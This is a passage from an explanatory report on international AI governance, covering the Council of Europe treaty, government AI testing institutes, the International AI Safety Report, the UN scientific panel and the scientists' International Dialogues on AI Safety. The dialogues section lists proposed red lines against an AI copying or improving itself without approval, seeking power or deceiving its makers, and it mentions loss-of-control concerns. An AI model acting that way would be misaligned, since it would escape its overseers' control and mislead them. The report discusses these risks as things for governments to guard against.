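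The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote a binding treaty on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not cover national defence and lets them exempt national security. It therefore barely addresses rivalry between great powers. China has not signed it.

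### Testers and scientific panels

The summits also produced some technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed a network of government AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes test models together. In their first joint exercise, on a model from Meta, they found that small differences in method could change the results. The same kind of difficulty divided the seismologists in 1959, but it is easier for friendly governments to resolve.

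The network has since moved away from the word "safety". The British institute now has "Security" in its name, the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 the network adopted a name that refers to measurement and evaluation. China is not a member, but in early 2025 it set up its own counterpart, a loose association of research institutions. Triolo suggests that existing institutes could run the incident channel, which would give American and Chinese technical staff a reason to talk.

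Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with about 100 contributors. Experts from about 30 countries, including China, advise on it. The report summarises what researchers know about AI's abilities, risks and safeguards but recommends no policies, which makes it easier for governments with different aims to accept. Even so, the United States reportedly declined to back the second edition.

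In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel will summarise research, as the UN's climate panel does, and governments and companies will discuss its findings at the Dialogue. Neither covers military AI. The Assembly created both bodies without a vote, but the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026. Americans serve on the panel as individuals.

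The UN panel and Bengio's group now review much the same evidence. The panel represents more countries, while Bengio's group has more experience and can probably work faster. A finding they agreed on would be more convincing than one from either alone, but neither can inspect a company's unreleased models, so both will be out of date on the systems that worry people most.

The Security Council could in theory do much more, because its decisions can bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so the Council can only do what both accept. An Anthropic co-founder and a Chinese researcher spoke at its first meeting on AI, in 2023. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported.

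### The specialists' own channel

Scientists meet separately through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a track-two forum much like Pugwash. Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened its first meeting in England in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists proposed five "red lines". An AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers. In Venice, they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies together and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai, in July 2025, they asked developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

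It is hard to find a government decision that these meetings caused. No country has adopted the red lines as law. Companies now use AI heavily to build its successors, which brings them closer to the first red line, although people still supervise the work. The United States and China resumed their talks after Mythos alarmed them, not after a scientists' statement.

The scientists may have had a slower influence in China. Chinese delegates in Geneva treated loss of control as theoretical in 2024, and Xi now regularly says that AI must stay under human control. Yao was in a good position to contribute to this change, since Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work. But Chinese officials could also have learned about the danger from American incidents, or from their own researchers without any meetings with foreign scientists. Historians could trace the influence of Pugwash only after Soviet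 archives and participants became accessible, so the lack of visible results after three years is weak evidence that the scientists had no influence.

The dialogues would be more likely to change something if they took on a narrower task. Governments need a definition of an incident, and the scientists could draft one and test it against the cases companies disclosed this summer.

### Who is missing

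| Arrangement | Form | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Mutual restraint, without verification | Russia and the other nuclear powers |
| November 2026 understanding on military AI | Mutual restraint, unwritten | Every country except the United States and China |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Information exchange | Companies, allies and independent specialists |
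| Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Mutual restraint among exporters | China, which is the target |
| Summits | Mostly information exchange | China from the Seoul thresholds, the United States and Britain from the Paris statement |
| Network of institutes | Information exchange | China |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Information exchange | The United States, as a backer of the second edition |
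| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Information exchange | The United States opposes the panel; both exclude military AI |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Information exchange between specialists | Governments, as parties to any promise |

None of the arrangements in the table is a mobilisation or involves joint ownership. The people who know most about testing models meet in a network that does not include China, while Treasury and trade officials lead the talks that do. Companies would usually be the first to know of an incident, but they have no announced role in the channel for reporting one.

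Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They could name the offices that will run the channel without either country giving up any chips. Two deadlines soon after the summit may make even that harder. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until about mid-February, to get a licence under the new rule.
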